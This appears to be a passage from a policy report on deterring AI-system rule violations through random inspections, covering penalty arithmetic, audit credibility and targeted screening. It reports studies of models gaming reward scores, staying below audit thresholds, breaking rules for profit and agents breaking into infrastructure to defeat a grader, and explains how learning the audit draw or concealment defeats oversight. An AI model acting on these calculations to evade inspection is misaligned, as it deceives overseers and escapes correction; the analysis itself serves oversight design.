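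A system that plans ahead could respond to the threat of a penalty before receiving one. It would need a roughly accurate estimate of how likely detection is and a goal that the penalty would set back. A system that aims to keep its current goals might avoid conduct that leads to retraining, and one that needs access to customers or tools might avoid conduct that leads to withdrawal.

Such a system may have little to lose, because developers often replace models quickly. Suppose a violation is worth as much to a system as one month of deployment. If the system has twelve months left before it is replaced, withdrawal gives a penalty ratio of 12 and a break-even probability of 7.7%. If it has one month left, the ratio is 1 and the break-even probability is 50%. A p of 3% is too low to deter the violation in either case. A system may lose even less if its successors or other copies will pursue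 its goals anyway.

Withdrawal also has to be possible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for AI agents, and notes that effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, their autonomy. Restoring an earlier version of a system also doesn't undo an irreversible action the system has taken. A violation that puts a system beyond anyone's control would leave inspectors with no penalty to impose, even if they discovered it the next day. Deterring violations like that depends on catching the preparations for them.

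### When many copies share one fate

Companies may run thousands of copies of the same AI model. If a violation by one copy leads to the withdrawal of all of them, a very low p for each copy can still add up to a serious threat. Suppose 1,000 copies are committing violations after five years of yearly doubling, when p is 0.09% for each. The chance of finding at least one within a year is

1 − (1 − p)^1,000 = 61%

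If a single decision-maker, such as the model's developer, gains from all 1,000 violations and stands to lose all 1,000 copies, the penalty ratio needs to be only about 0.64, rather than 1,070. A loss worth about two-thirds of what the violations would earn is then enough to deter them.

With a maximum penalty ratio of 100, the 1,000 copies would reach break-even after about 11.6 years of doubling, ten years later than a single copy. If the number of violating copies grew as fast as total activity, the chance of exposure would stay at 61% and they would never reach break-even. The shared penalty is therefore one of the few arrangements that could keep a fixed number of inspectors effective for a while, but only if several conditions hold.

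Inspectors have to trace the violation to the model. They may find that a deployment falsified its records without knowing whether the cause was the model, the operator's instructions or a third-party tool. Developers could also release slightly altered versions and argue that the finding applies to only one of them. The 61% chance of exposure also falls if inspectors share blind spots. It drops to about 47% if there is a 40% chance that the model's method of concealment fools every inspector.

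The authorities must also be willing to withdraw a widely used model. Having more copies in use raises the chance of finding a violation, but it also means a withdrawal would disrupt more businesses. A developer whose model runs hospitals and payment systems may reasonably doubt that anyone would switch it off over a falsified invoice. A temporary restriction or compulsory retraining would be easier to carry out, but it would also be a smaller penalty for the developer.

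Finally, the copies must act alike, or someone must decide for all of them. Suppose each copy decides separately and cares only about its own gain. If the other 999 violate, it faces a 61% chance of withdrawal almost regardless of what it does, because its own violation raises the chance of exposure by only about 0.04 percentage points. Each copy could then violate even though all of them would be better off if none did. Copies that reliably reach the same decision would avoid this problem, since one could not violate unless the others did too.

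A developer or a coordinated model could also reduce the risk by violating less often. If ten copies violate instead of 1,000, the yearly chance of exposure falls to about 0.9%, and the required penalty ratio rises to about 106. Stigler notes that because risk compounds, criminals have a strong incentive to make very few attempts at very large sums. A shared penalty should therefore work better against widespread small violations than against a few large ones.

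### Training under rare and frequent audits

Under Becker's formula, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 deters as much as a 20% chance of a fine of 5, provided the offender cares only about the average fine. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for a 1.7-billion-parameter language model in training. The model learned to write answers that a second model, the reward model, scored highly. Such training can raise scores without improving answers. For instance, when the reward model favoured confident, specific answers, models learned to invent details about things that don't exist.

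Wang and colleagues audited a random share of the answers. They replaced each audited answer's score with one from two stronger reward models, and imposed a fine if the original score exceeded the new one by more than a set tolerance. They varied the audit probability and the size of the fine but kept their product constant. Other models then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than those it gave before this training.

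| Audit probability | Size of fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Every answer | none | 75.7% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The share of comparisons won rose by about four percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 6.5 points). Rare severe audits cut the share of score gains not justified by better answers from 41% to 20%, but the judges saw hardly any improvement.

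Audits impose fines, but they also make the scores used in training more accurate, so frequent audits might help simply by providing better information. Wang and colleagues tested this with a 5% audit rate, corrected scores and no fine. The model won 68.0% of comparisons without the fine and 70.9% with it, which suggests that the fine accounted for much of the benefit.

This result probably comes from how the training works, not from any attitude to risk. A rare, very large fine creates an extreme training signal, so a few fined answers dominate each update to the model. A model that could foresee audits and weigh the odds might respond differently. The experiment also used a very small model by current standards, and each partial-audit condition had only three training runs.

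Even so, the result is a warning for anyone planning to offset a falling p with larger penalties. Each training run produced about 307,000 answers, so a 2% audit rate meant about 6,100 audits. At 0.09% there would have been fewer than 300, each carrying a fine of more than 1,000. Developers have an advantage over other enforcers because they can turn one discovered violation into many training examples. That would make the signal less erratic, though the model might learn to avoid only the kinds of violation that inspectors had found.

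Wang and colleagues also tested targeted audits, which checked answers when two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed threshold. With these audits, the model won 73.1% of comparisons, but disagreements became more common during training, so the audits covered 8.2% of answers instead of the intended 5%. Per audit, random and targeted checks improved the answers by about the same amount.

Under targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold. The excess was 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits, which had no threshold to avoid. This may mean that the model was learning to avoid audits by staying just below the threshold, although the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

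### Telling models about the chance of an audit

Models can also respond to audits they only read about. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models to report which parts of a question had influenced their answers. The researchers could verify a report by changing one part of the question at a time and seeing whether the answer changed, but a limited budget allowed them to check only some parts.

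If the auditor mostly checks whatever the model calls important, a model can avoid these checks, and the risk of losing points to measurement error, by reporting nothing as important. When Zhang and colleagues stated the payoffs explicitly, the models switched almost completely from hiding influences under this rule to reporting them truthfully when audits did not depend on the report. This shows that models can work out how to avoid an audit when someone spells out the incentives, though real operators would rarely do so in such detail.

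*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) used a more realistic setting. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier. An environmental regulation called for a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. Some prompts described an unlikely audit with a $2,400 fine, a possible audit with a $4,800 fine, or a likely audit with a $7,200 fine. The company would keep the savings even if it paid the fine, so by Becker's condition the smallest fine deters only if detection is certain, and the largest deters if the chance of detection is at least one in three.

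When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding an unlikely audit and a small fine reduced compliance to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time. Gemini returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine was large. Some models therefore complied less under a weak threat than under no threat. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where fining parents for collecting their children late led to more lateness because parents treated the fine as the price of being late.

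News about other companies had large effects too. When the prompt described the regulation without telling anyone to follow it and mentioned only the weak threat, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. That rose to 92% when the prompt added that a peer company had been fined. Hearing that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the effect was statistically significant for only two models. With the same wording and weak threat, a tight deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models.

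The experiment cannot separate the effect of a likelier audit from the effect of a larger fine, because the two rose together. Each combination of model and prompt had at most 25 usable trials, so individual percentages could be off by about ten points in either direction. The company would have paid the fine, so the experiment shows how models weigh a penalty to the business they serve. It does not test how they respond to the threat of being retrained or withdrawn themselves.

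The results still affect how an inspectorate should describe its programme. If it announces that p is 3% and the fine is moderate, some AI agents that would have obeyed a plain command could work out that violating is profitable. Publicising actual penalties looks more promising, but an inspectorate that finds about two violations a year would have little to publicise. The results also matter for shared penalties, because when copies of the same model were given identical prompts, some complied and others did not. Finding one violation therefore shows that the model is capable of violating, but not how many other copies are doing the same.

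### Field trials with people

Researchers have also tested audits on people by choosing at random who would face one. The economist Benjamin Olken studied village road projects in Indonesia, where some villages were told before construction that government auditors would check their spending. Less money went missing in those villages than in villages where audits remained unlikely. Engineers estimated what each road had actually cost instead of relying on the villages' accounts, so the study is good evidence that a credible threat of an audit can reduce hidden misconduct.

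David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with similar, eligible workplaces they had not picked. Injuries fell at the inspected workplaces. The inspection itself made the difference, perhaps by revealing hazards that managers then fixed, so the study provides little evidence about workplaces that merely know they might be inspected.

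Tax authorities have run similar experiments. In Denmark, taxpayers who received letters threatening an audit reported more income, mainly income that no employer or bank had reported to the authorities. Such income is the part of the tax system most like the unmeasured region, and the result suggests that people adjust what they hide when detection becomes more likely.

These trials tested inspections that were certain, fairly likely or already completed. In the running example, an operator has a one in 20 chance of an inspection in the first year and a one in 640 chance after five years of doubling. People may respond differently to such unlikely inspections, even if the penalty is proportionately larger.

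## Keeping the threat of inspection believable

The deterrence condition assumes that the inspectorate keeps to its announced inspection rate and that operators believe it will. Either assumption can fail. An inspectorate that has promised to inspect 5% of deployments may run short of staff, or may decide that inspecting compliant firms wastes money. Operators cannot observe the actual rate, so they must infer it from the inspections they experience or hear about.

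### The inspection game

Economists use the inspection game to model an inspector who makes no binding promise. An operator decides whether to violate and an inspector decides whether to inspect, each without seeing the other's choice. As before, B is the operator's gain from an uncaught violation and L is the loss from a caught one. C is the cost of an inspection, and R is the value to the inspector of catching a violation. Suppose that inspections always find violations.

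| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Operator violates | Operator loses L, inspector gains R − C | Operator gains B, inspector gets 0 |
| Operator complies | Operator gets 0, inspector loses C | Both get 0 |

If the operator complies, the inspector would rather save the cost of visiting. If the inspector doesn't visit, the operator would rather violate, which makes a visit worthwhile again. In every cell of the table, one side would do better by switching. Kolokoltsov and colleagues note that the game therefore has a single equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random.

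Each side's rate has to leave the other side with nothing to gain from switching. The inspector is indifferent when the expected value of a catch equals the cost of looking, so

violation rate = C / R

The operator is indifferent when a × L = (1 − a) × B, which gives

inspection rate = B / (B + L)

Suppose an inspection costs $5,000 and a catch is worth $500,000 to the inspector. An operator gains $1 million from a violation that succeeds and loses $19 million from one that fails. Then 1% of operators violate, and the inspector examines 5% of all operators, which is the detection probability at which a violator breaks even on average. If the government raises the loss to $99 million, the inspection rate falls to 1%, but 1% of operators still violate.

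A higher penalty makes violating less attractive, so inspectors find less and cut back until violating is again as attractive as complying. Society spends less on inspections but has as many violations as before. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes this as a serious challenge to the idea of deterrence through punishment.

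In this game, reducing violations requires changing the inspector's incentives. *Understanding the Interaction between Cyclists' Traffic Violations and Enforcement Strategies* simulated three levels of enforcement cost. In one version, the violation rate fluctuated around 43% at the lowest cost, 71% at the middle and 86% at the highest, while the enforcement rate stayed around 60%. Agarwal and colleagues find a similar equilibrium for an AI agent and an AI auditor, and add a cost to the auditor for challenging good work. If inspecting a compliant operator cost the inspector in the example another $5,000, the violation rate would roughly double to 2%.

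The paradox applies only when inspectors have hours to spare. In the running example, 100 inspectors working full time can raise p to 3% at most. That is too low to deter anyone if the penalty ratio is below about 32, so raising the ratio above that level would reduce violations. With a still higher ratio, the inspectorate could maintain deterrence with fewer inspections, and a government that sees it find few violations may well cut its budget.

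### Do higher penalties really make no difference?

Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that the paradox disappears in finite populations. In their model, people and inspectors each copy peers who have done better. In an infinite population, violations and inspections cycle endlessly around their equilibrium rates. In a finite one, chance eventually eliminates one kind of behaviour, which cannot return because there is nobody left to copy it from. High penalties make violating more likely to disappear. Penalties barely above the gain from violating also suppress violations, and moderate penalties work worst.

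When inspectors are extremely scarce in their model, the penalty no longer affects the outcome, which depends instead on whether the initial violation rate is above or below C / R. If it starts above, violations die out. If it starts below, violations are too few to make inspecting worthwhile, so the inspectors stop and everyone eventually violates.

This result is less relevant to AI inspection than it sounds. In the model, every citizen who plays a round faces an inspector, however few inspectors there are. Having fewer inspectors makes their behaviour change faster without reducing coverage, whereas in the running example it reduces coverage directly. Real inspectorates can also resume inspections after stopping, and real operators can invent a violation that nobody else is committing.

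In Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker's laboratory experiments with the inspection game, higher punishments reduced offences as well as inspections. They attributed this to limits in how far people reason about what the other side will do. AI systems that reason further ahead might behave more as game theory predicts, with higher punishments reducing inspections but not offences.

### What an inspector gains by committing in advance

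An inspector who can make a binding promise avoids the paradox. Suppose the inspector in the first example commits to examining 5.1% of operators instead of settling at 5%. Operators then do slightly better by complying than by violating, so in theory the violation rate falls from 1% to zero.

Once the promise to inspect has made everyone comply, each visit costs $5,000 and finds nothing, so the inspector would like to skip it. Operators who expect this will not believe the promise. A legislature could make it more credible by fixing the inspection budget several years ahead, and outsiders could check that the inspectorate draws its sample as announced. Judging inspectors by how many proper inspections they complete would also help, because judging them by how many violations they find gives them a reason to cut back whenever deterrence succeeds.

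von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector who has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods, while the other party can count the visits. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use in 12 months and the penalty equals the gain from a violation. The inspector should then visit in the first month with a probability of 1 in 13. If the visit is still unused with two months left, the probability rises to 1 in 3, and in the last month a visit is certain. If the inspector commits to such a schedule, the other party obeys the rules as long as a visit remains.

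An inspectorate should return deployments to the selection pool immediately after inspecting them. If it excluded them until the following year, operators that had just passed would know they wouldn't be inspected again that year, and the threat of inspection would no longer deter them from violations in the remaining months.

### What operators learn from not being inspected

Even an inspectorate that keeps its promise can lose credibility by chance. Suppose a firm knows that the inspectorate examines either 5% or 1% of deployments in each period and considers the two equally likely. A 1% inspectorate leaves a given deployment alone for 50 periods with a probability of 0.99^50, or 60.5%. For a 5% inspectorate, the probability is 0.95^50, or 7.7%. After 50 periods without an inspection, the firm should therefore believe that

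probability of the weak inspectorate = 60.5 / (60.5 + 7.7) = 89%

| Periods without an inspection | Belief that the inspectorate is weak | Inspection rate the firm expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 2.6% |
| 25 | 74% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 89% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 1.1% |

A firm with 50 deployments learns as much in one year as a firm with one deployment learns in 50, if inspectors draw each deployment independently. With a find probability of 60%, the firm's estimate of p falls from 1.8% to about 0.9%. If its penalty ratio is 100, its break-even value is about 1%, so it will now violate even if the true p is 3%.

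Even if an inspectorate really examines 5% of deployments, about one such firm in 13 will have no inspection in a given year. A single visit would largely correct a firm's mistaken belief that the inspectorate is weak, because a visit is five times as likely to come from the strong inspectorate as from the weak one. It therefore cancels out about 39 missed inspections.

In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, Lukyanov (2026) builds this kind of learning into a model in which the inspector also chooses how much effort to make. Some inspectors lack capacity and audit at a low fixed rate. Others function properly and audit more often when they make more effort, though even they sometimes fail to complete an audit. The firm sees whether an audit takes place but does not know which kind of inspector it faces.

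In Lukyanov's numerical example, the constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, while the functioning inspector audits 20% of the time with low effort and 80% with high effort. An audit detects a violation 90% of the time. The firm gains 1 unit if its violation goes undetected and loses 4 if it is detected, so a firm that cares only about the current period violates when it expects an audit rate below about 22%.

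Suppose the firm thinks the two kinds of inspector are equally likely and expects a functioning one to exert high effort. One missed audit raises the firm's belief that the inspector is constrained to 83%, because a functioning inspector would have missed it only 20% of the time. The firm now expects an audit rate of 15% and violates. This can happen even when the inspector is functioning and trying as hard as possible, because effort reassures the firm only if an audit takes place. The more the firm expected from a functioning inspector, the more strongly a missed audit suggests that the inspector is constrained.

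Firms that care about the future are harder to tempt, because a detected violation ends their relationship with the inspector and any future gains from it. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits still leads them to violate, provided the inspector is not already fairly confident that the firm is committed to complying. A run of 61 missed audits is enough for the proof if the firm values each period half as much as the one before, compared with 575 if it values each period at 90% of the one before and 9,892 at 99%.

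These figures are the number of missed audits that guarantee a violation, so violations could begin much earlier, or never. In the 90% case, the proof establishes only about a one in 220,000 chance of such a long run of missed audits. Completed audits can interrupt the process by improving both the inspector's reputation and the firm's. The result also requires that firms observe which audits take place, and that constrained inspectors audit less than functioning inspectors who make little effort. The proof therefore shows that the trap can exist, but gives no useful estimate of how common it is.

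Lukyanov's analysis also favours guaranteeing a minimum level of inspection. Suppose the two possible inspection rates in the earlier table were 2% and 4% instead of 1% and 5%. The average would still be 3%, but after 50 missed inspections the firm would expect a rate of 2.5% instead of 1.5%. A reserve of staff or money that keeps the inspection rate from falling too far in bad years could therefore protect credibility better than extra capacity in good years.

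Guarantees like this cannot hide a real decline in coverage. If activity has outgrown the inspectors, an operator can correctly conclude from the lack of visits that they are overwhelmed.

### When violations overwhelm enforcement

An operator who breaks the rules can also make it safer for others to break them. Bekar and Carlaw (2022), in *A Dynamic Theory of Deterrence and Compliance*, assume that the true risk of being caught falls as violations increase, and that people judge this risk from recent violations and arrests. These two assumptions are enough to produce waves of high and low crime.

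*The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) shows that the same population can settle into a state with many violations or one with few. Mark Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009) gives a small example. Al and Bob can each comply with a rule at a cost of $10, or break it and risk a $15 penalty. The authorities can punish only one person per round. A lone violator is certain to pay $15, so complying is cheaper. If both violate, each has a 50% chance of being punished and pays $7.50 on average, which is less than the $10 cost of complying.

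Al chooses first and can work out that if he violates, Bob will prefer to violate too. Both therefore violate, and the authorities punish one of them every round. If the authorities could punish two people, both men would comply and nobody would be punished.

Inspectors face the same problem because following up on violations takes time away from inspections. Suppose that in the running example each violation they find requires 500 extra hours of investigation and legal work before anyone pays a penalty.

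| Share of deployments in violation | Average hours per inspection, with follow-up | Inspections a year | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.3 | 2,982 | 3.0% |
| 5% | 65 | 2,308 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 80 | 1,875 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 200 | 750 | 0.75% |
| 100% | 350 | 429 | 0.43% |

If the penalty ratio is 50, violating is profitable when p is below about 2%. When few operators violate, p is 3%, so violations stay rare. If a shock pushes the share of violators above about 9%, p drops below 2%, more operators start to violate, and p falls further until everyone violates. Removing the original cause will not restore compliance. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) warns that automated flags can cause similar congestion when people must review them.

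### Reversing the spiral by concentrating penalties

Kleiman's solution for Al and Bob needs no extra capacity. The authorities announce that if both men violate, they will punish Al. Al would now be certain to be punished for violating, so he complies. Bob is then the only possible violator, so he would also be certain to be punished, and he complies too. In theory, this works for an ordered list of any number of people, because nobody wants to be the first violator on it.

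Inspectors who catch only a few percent of violators cannot threaten anyone with certain punishment, but they can concentrate on one group at a time. Suppose all 60,000 deployments are in violation. If the inspectors cover all of them, p is 0.43%. If they announce that they will inspect only one group of 6,000, p within that group is 4.3%, which is high enough to make its operators comply. Keeping p at 3% for that group then takes only 15,000 hours a year, because there are no more violations to follow up. The other 135,000 hours are enough to raise p to 3.9% in the next group of 6,000. The inspectors can continue until everyone complies, though the last groups have to be smaller.

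Kleiman and Kilmer find that concentrating sanctions takes less punishment to tip a population into compliance than applying them at random, especially if warnings come first. Kleiman's report to the US Justice Department, *When Brute Force Fails*, recommends concentrating enforcement on particular offences, offenders, times and places, and warning the people concerned directly. Kleiman points to a probation programme called HOPE and a drug crackdown in High Point as evidence that this can work. In both programmes, the authorities could identify offenders and warn them personally, but an AI inspectorate may not know who is breaking the rules.

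Concentrating inspections also depends on having enough capacity to keep everyone compliant once they comply. After one year of doubling, p would be only 1.5% across 120,000 deployments, even if nobody were violating. With a break-even value of about 2%, the inspectors could still deter violations in about 92,000 deployments, but only by leaving the other 28,000 uninspected, and the operators of those deployments would soon notice.

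### Why the draw must stay unpredictable

Operators and AI systems should know that random inspections take place but should not be able to find out which deployments inspectors will choose. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows that rare audits can deter every type of AI agent in its model if evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the penalty can be much larger than the loss of the task's reward.

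If an agent can learn the draw at some cost, there is a minimum audit rate that no penalty can reduce. A simple version of the argument shows why. Suppose the agent pays E to find out whether an audit is coming and violates only if none is. It never pays the penalty, so its expected profit is (1 − a) × B − E. To make this unprofitable, the inspectorate needs

audit rate ≥ 1 − E / B

L does not appear in this condition. If learning the draw costs half of what a violation would earn, inspectors must audit at least half of all units. An audit rate of 5% is safe only if learning the draw costs at least 95% of the gain. A leak therefore does the most harm to programmes that combine rare audits with severe penalties.

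The draw is safest when made after the conduct in question, using records that the inspected system cannot change, because nobody can then learn the result before acting. The inspectorate can still publish its rate and method in advance and later let outsiders confirm that it followed them. It should not let a system that might be inspected help run the selection.

Gans and Holden apply their conditions to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents expected a check on whether they had solved their tasks as intended, but OpenAI's grader did not perform one. Their belief changed their behaviour, but mostly by leading them to try to learn about the check and defeat it.

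The agents expected to lose at most the credit for the task, and stopping earned them nothing, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than giving up. OpenAI had also fixed the grader in advance, so the agents could benefit from learning about it. Evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden blame the size of the penalty and the timing of the draw. They suggest giving agents some credit for stopping when a task has no authorised solution, because this lowers the net gain from a violation.

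In Gans and Holden's model, more auditing can lower the share of violators who are caught, because the agents it fails to deter put more effort into concealment. If erasing evidence is easy enough, no audit rate or penalty deters every type of agent.

A developer could also make tests indistinguishable from real work. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* argues that an AI system unsure whether a task is real may behave well in both tests and real work, while a misaligned system may sometimes reveal itself during a test. The same uncertainty could help an inspectorate that can run many tests but inspects few real deployments, as long as the systems do not learn to tell tests from real work.

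### Why some detections must be visible

Inspections that nobody hears about deter only the operators who experience them. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of programmes against violent crime, quotes the criminologists Zimring and Hawkins, who compared the threat of punishment to "a form of advertising". In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, one model complied much more when told that a competitor had been fined, which gives some support for this in AI systems.

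The inspectorate in the running example has found few violations to publicize, but it could also publish its 3,000 completed inspections, which would be much better evidence of its capacity. A firm that had gone a year without a visit could see that inspectors had been busy elsewhere. In Lukyanov's model, too, a list of violations found does not reveal how many audits took place. Operators should be free to confirm publicly that they were inspected, so that nobody has to trust the inspectorate's own count.

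If the inspectorate publishes the details of a detection, others could learn what inspectors look for. It can instead announce the violation and the penalty without explaining how it found the evidence. It would still need to give independent reviewers the full record, because otherwise it could exaggerate its success.

When the inspection rate falls below what deterrence requires, an inspectorate might prefer to hide its numbers and hope that operators overestimate them. This could work for a while, but operators with many deployments would learn the real rate from their own experience within a year or two. They would then have reason to distrust later announcements, including a true one that capacity had recovered.

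### Signs that belief is failing

The most direct sign is a rising violation rate among randomly chosen deployments. In the running example, a rise would be slow to show. Inspectors would expect to find 1.8 violations a year, and chance alone would produce five or more in about 4% of years. The violation rate would have to increase about 2.6-fold before they had a 50% chance of finding five or more in a year.

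Minor breaches give an earlier warning because there are more of them. If 5% of deployments have incomplete records or late reports and inspectors find 60% of these, they will record about 90 a year. A rise to 112 would be hard to explain by chance. Such a rise would warrant investigation, but it would not prove that serious violations have increased, because operators may neglect minor rules for other reasons.

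Inspectors can also compare operators by the time since their last inspection. If inspectors find violations more often after long gaps, operators are probably taking the lack of visits as a sign that inspection is unlikely. The comparison works only for deployments chosen at random, because in targeted inspections the effect of the gap can't be separated from the effect of whatever made inspectors suspicious.

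Some signs that the threat is becoming less believable appear inside the inspectorate before operators react. If inspectors complete fewer inspections than announced, or take longer and longer to penalize the violations they find, operators will eventually notice. A growing backlog of unresolved cases is particularly worrying, because it means each new violation is already reducing the risk other violators face.

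A fall in finds may reflect better concealment instead of better compliance. Planted test violations would show whether the find probability has dropped.

Developers can test more directly whether an AI system believes the threat of inspection. They can place the system in a simulated job, give it the inspectorate's actual record of inspections and penalties, and see whether it complies less than when it reads only the official announcement.

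## Getting more detection from the same hours

Inspectors who choose deployments at random spend nearly all their hours on compliant ones. In the running example, about 2,997 of the 3,000 inspections each year are of compliant deployments. If inspectors knew which deployments were more likely to contain a violation, they could catch more violators in the same hours.

### Inspecting where the risk is highest

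New York City got more detection from its inspections of illegally subdivided homes, which are a serious fire hazard. Inspectors used to follow up the most alarming complaints, and in 13% of cases they found conditions bad enough to order people out. After analysts combined several sets of city data to predict where the worst cases were, that share rose above 70%. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) uses this success to introduce a warning about the method.

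Suppose a similar analysis shows that 48 of the 60 violations in the running example occur in the 6,000 deployments that handle other firms' money. If all 3,000 inspections go to that group, p there is 30%, and inspectors find about 14 violations a year instead of 1.8. But the 12 violators in the other 54,000 deployments run no risk of being caught. Once operators work out the rule, violators will move there and inspectors will find nothing, so every group needs some random inspection.

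How much inspection a group of deployments needs depends on what its operators stand to gain and lose. Suppose the penalty ratio is 20 for deployments that handle money and 100 for the rest, so the break-even probabilities are 4.8% and 1.0%. Equal-chance inspection gives everyone a p of 3%, which deters the second group but not the first. Inspectors could reach both break-even values with about 480 inspections in the first group and 890 in the second, or 1,370 in total. With equal chances, they would need about 4,760.

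This works only if operators cannot change groups. An operator that passes off a money-handling deployment as an ordinary one faces a p of 1.0%, far below its break-even value. Even the small language model in Wang and colleagues' experiment may have learned to stay just below an audit threshold. An inspectorate should define groups by facts that are hard to disguise, such as which systems a deployment can access.

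### Dividing a limited number of audits

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out the best division for a setting in which people make claims and higher claims pay more. Their example is welfare applicants who might understate their savings, but an AI operator that reports good results to win contracts is in a similar position. In the model, an audit always reveals a false claim, and a false claim is worth

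payment − audit probability × penalty

People lie if the most profitable false claim is worth more than their honest one. Only the most profitable lie matters, so audits that make other lies even less attractive are wasted. When the budget is large enough, the best policy makes all the high claims equally profitable to fake:

audit probability = (payment − u) / penalty

Here u is what a liar can still expect to earn, and claims that pay less than u need no audits. Das and colleagues also describe a simple way to minimise the gain from lying. The auditor adds audits to the most profitable lie until it is no more profitable than the next one, then adds audits to both, and continues this way until the budget runs out.

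Suppose three kinds of claim pay $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, and the penalty for lying is $5,000. To make lying unprofitable, auditors must check just over 20% of the middle claims and 40% of the top ones. If 80% of people belong in the lowest group, 15% in the middle and 5% at the top, auditors need to check only about 5% of people.

However, an auditor with a budget of only 5% is in danger. If everyone made the top claim at once, each person would face a 5% chance of a $5,000 penalty. A false claim would still be worth $2,750 on average, so nobody would have a reason to return to honesty. Das and colleagues prove that no policy can rule out this outcome unless the number of audits exceeds

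number of people × (top payment − second-highest payment) / penalty

In the example, that is 20% of people. An auditor with a smaller budget does best by using it all on the top claims. The auditor needs about four times as much capacity as it uses when everyone is honest. The requirement also grows with the number of people, so a fixed budget eventually falls below it. Das and colleagues leave imperfect audits for future work, but if audits caught only 60% of false claims, the requirement would rise from 20% to 33%.

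Auditors can check agents less often when those agents have a lot to lose. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025), an agent caught making a false claim loses access to all future rounds. An audit probability of 5% then deters anyone whose future is worth at least 20 times the gain from one lie. If each remaining round is worth as much as one lie, the audit probability with j rounds left is about 1/j, which adds up to about 7.5 audits over 1,000 rounds and 14 over a million. This helps auditors keep up with growth in the number of tasks per agent, but not with growth in the number of agents. It also requires near-certain audits at the end, so it would save few audits on an AI system that its developer is about to replace.

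Where audits are placed can matter even when the total stays the same. In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) trained small neural networks in a game where a team earned rewards for completed tasks. Any agent that witnessed an unsafe task could stop it by reporting it, and agents that stayed silent risked being fined in random audits. The networks had already learned to stay silent. One allocation of audits gave a first group enough reason to report regardless of what the others did, then gave a second group enough reason to report once the first was doing so, and so on. This allocation reduced unsafe completions by 42 percentage points compared with one designed to deter every possible coalition as strongly as possible.

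This resembles Kleiman's solution for Al and Bob. Even with the better allocations, though, at most 26 of 192 runs nearly eliminated unsafe tasks while completing at least 90% of legitimate ones.

### When a safe group becomes risky

Risk scores also go out of date. In Che and colleagues' model, a group switches between high and low risk, and inspectors learn of a switch only by inspecting. Suppose a group stays safe for about four years at a time and risky for about one, so it is risky 20% of the time. If inspectors find the group safe and then stop visiting, the chance that it is risky is 9% after six months and 14% after a year.

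An inspectorate that always acts on its current risk estimates stops visiting groups that look safe, so it doesn't notice when they deteriorate. Che and colleagues prove that in the long run it does no better than an inspectorate that ignores its data. Under the best policy, inspectors never stop visiting a group, but when it looks safe enough they cut back to a level that keeps their estimate of its risk steady.

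This policy also makes the threat of inspection more believable. An inspector who values information has a reason to visit even when a violation is unlikely, so operators violate less. But the benefit disappears if operators see the inspectors' data, because they can then work out how closely they are being watched at any moment. An inspectorate should therefore keep its risk scores private and delay publishing the locations of violations it finds.

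### Screening every deployment automatically

Groups are a coarse guide to risk. An automated screen could read the records of every deployment and flag suspicious ones, leaving the 50-hour inspections to people. If it flags a share s of violating deployments and wrongly flags a share w of clean ones, then

flags = N × (f × s + (1 − f) × w)

where f is the share of deployments with a violation. After five years of doubling, the running example has 1.92 million deployments, of which 0.1% contain violations. A screen that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean deployments produces 1,728 correct flags and 19,181 false ones, about 20,900 in all. Inspectors can examine 3,000 of these, so each violator's risk is

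p = 0.9 × (3,000 / 20,909) × 0.6 = 7.7%

Without the screen, it would be 0.09%. The gain is about 83-fold because 8.3% of flagged deployments contain a violation, compared with 0.1% of all deployments. If there were still only 60 violations among the 1.92 million deployments, the chance of finding at least one in a year would rise from 5.5% to more than 99%.

Inspectors would find about 149 violations a year instead of 1.8. If each violation takes 500 hours of follow-up, as in the earlier example of overwhelmed enforcement, the inspectors can complete only about 2,000 inspections, a third fewer, and p drops to 5.2%. That is still a large improvement.

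The screen's false alarms affect the result much more than its misses do.

| Violations flagged | Clean deployments wrongly flagged | Total flags | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
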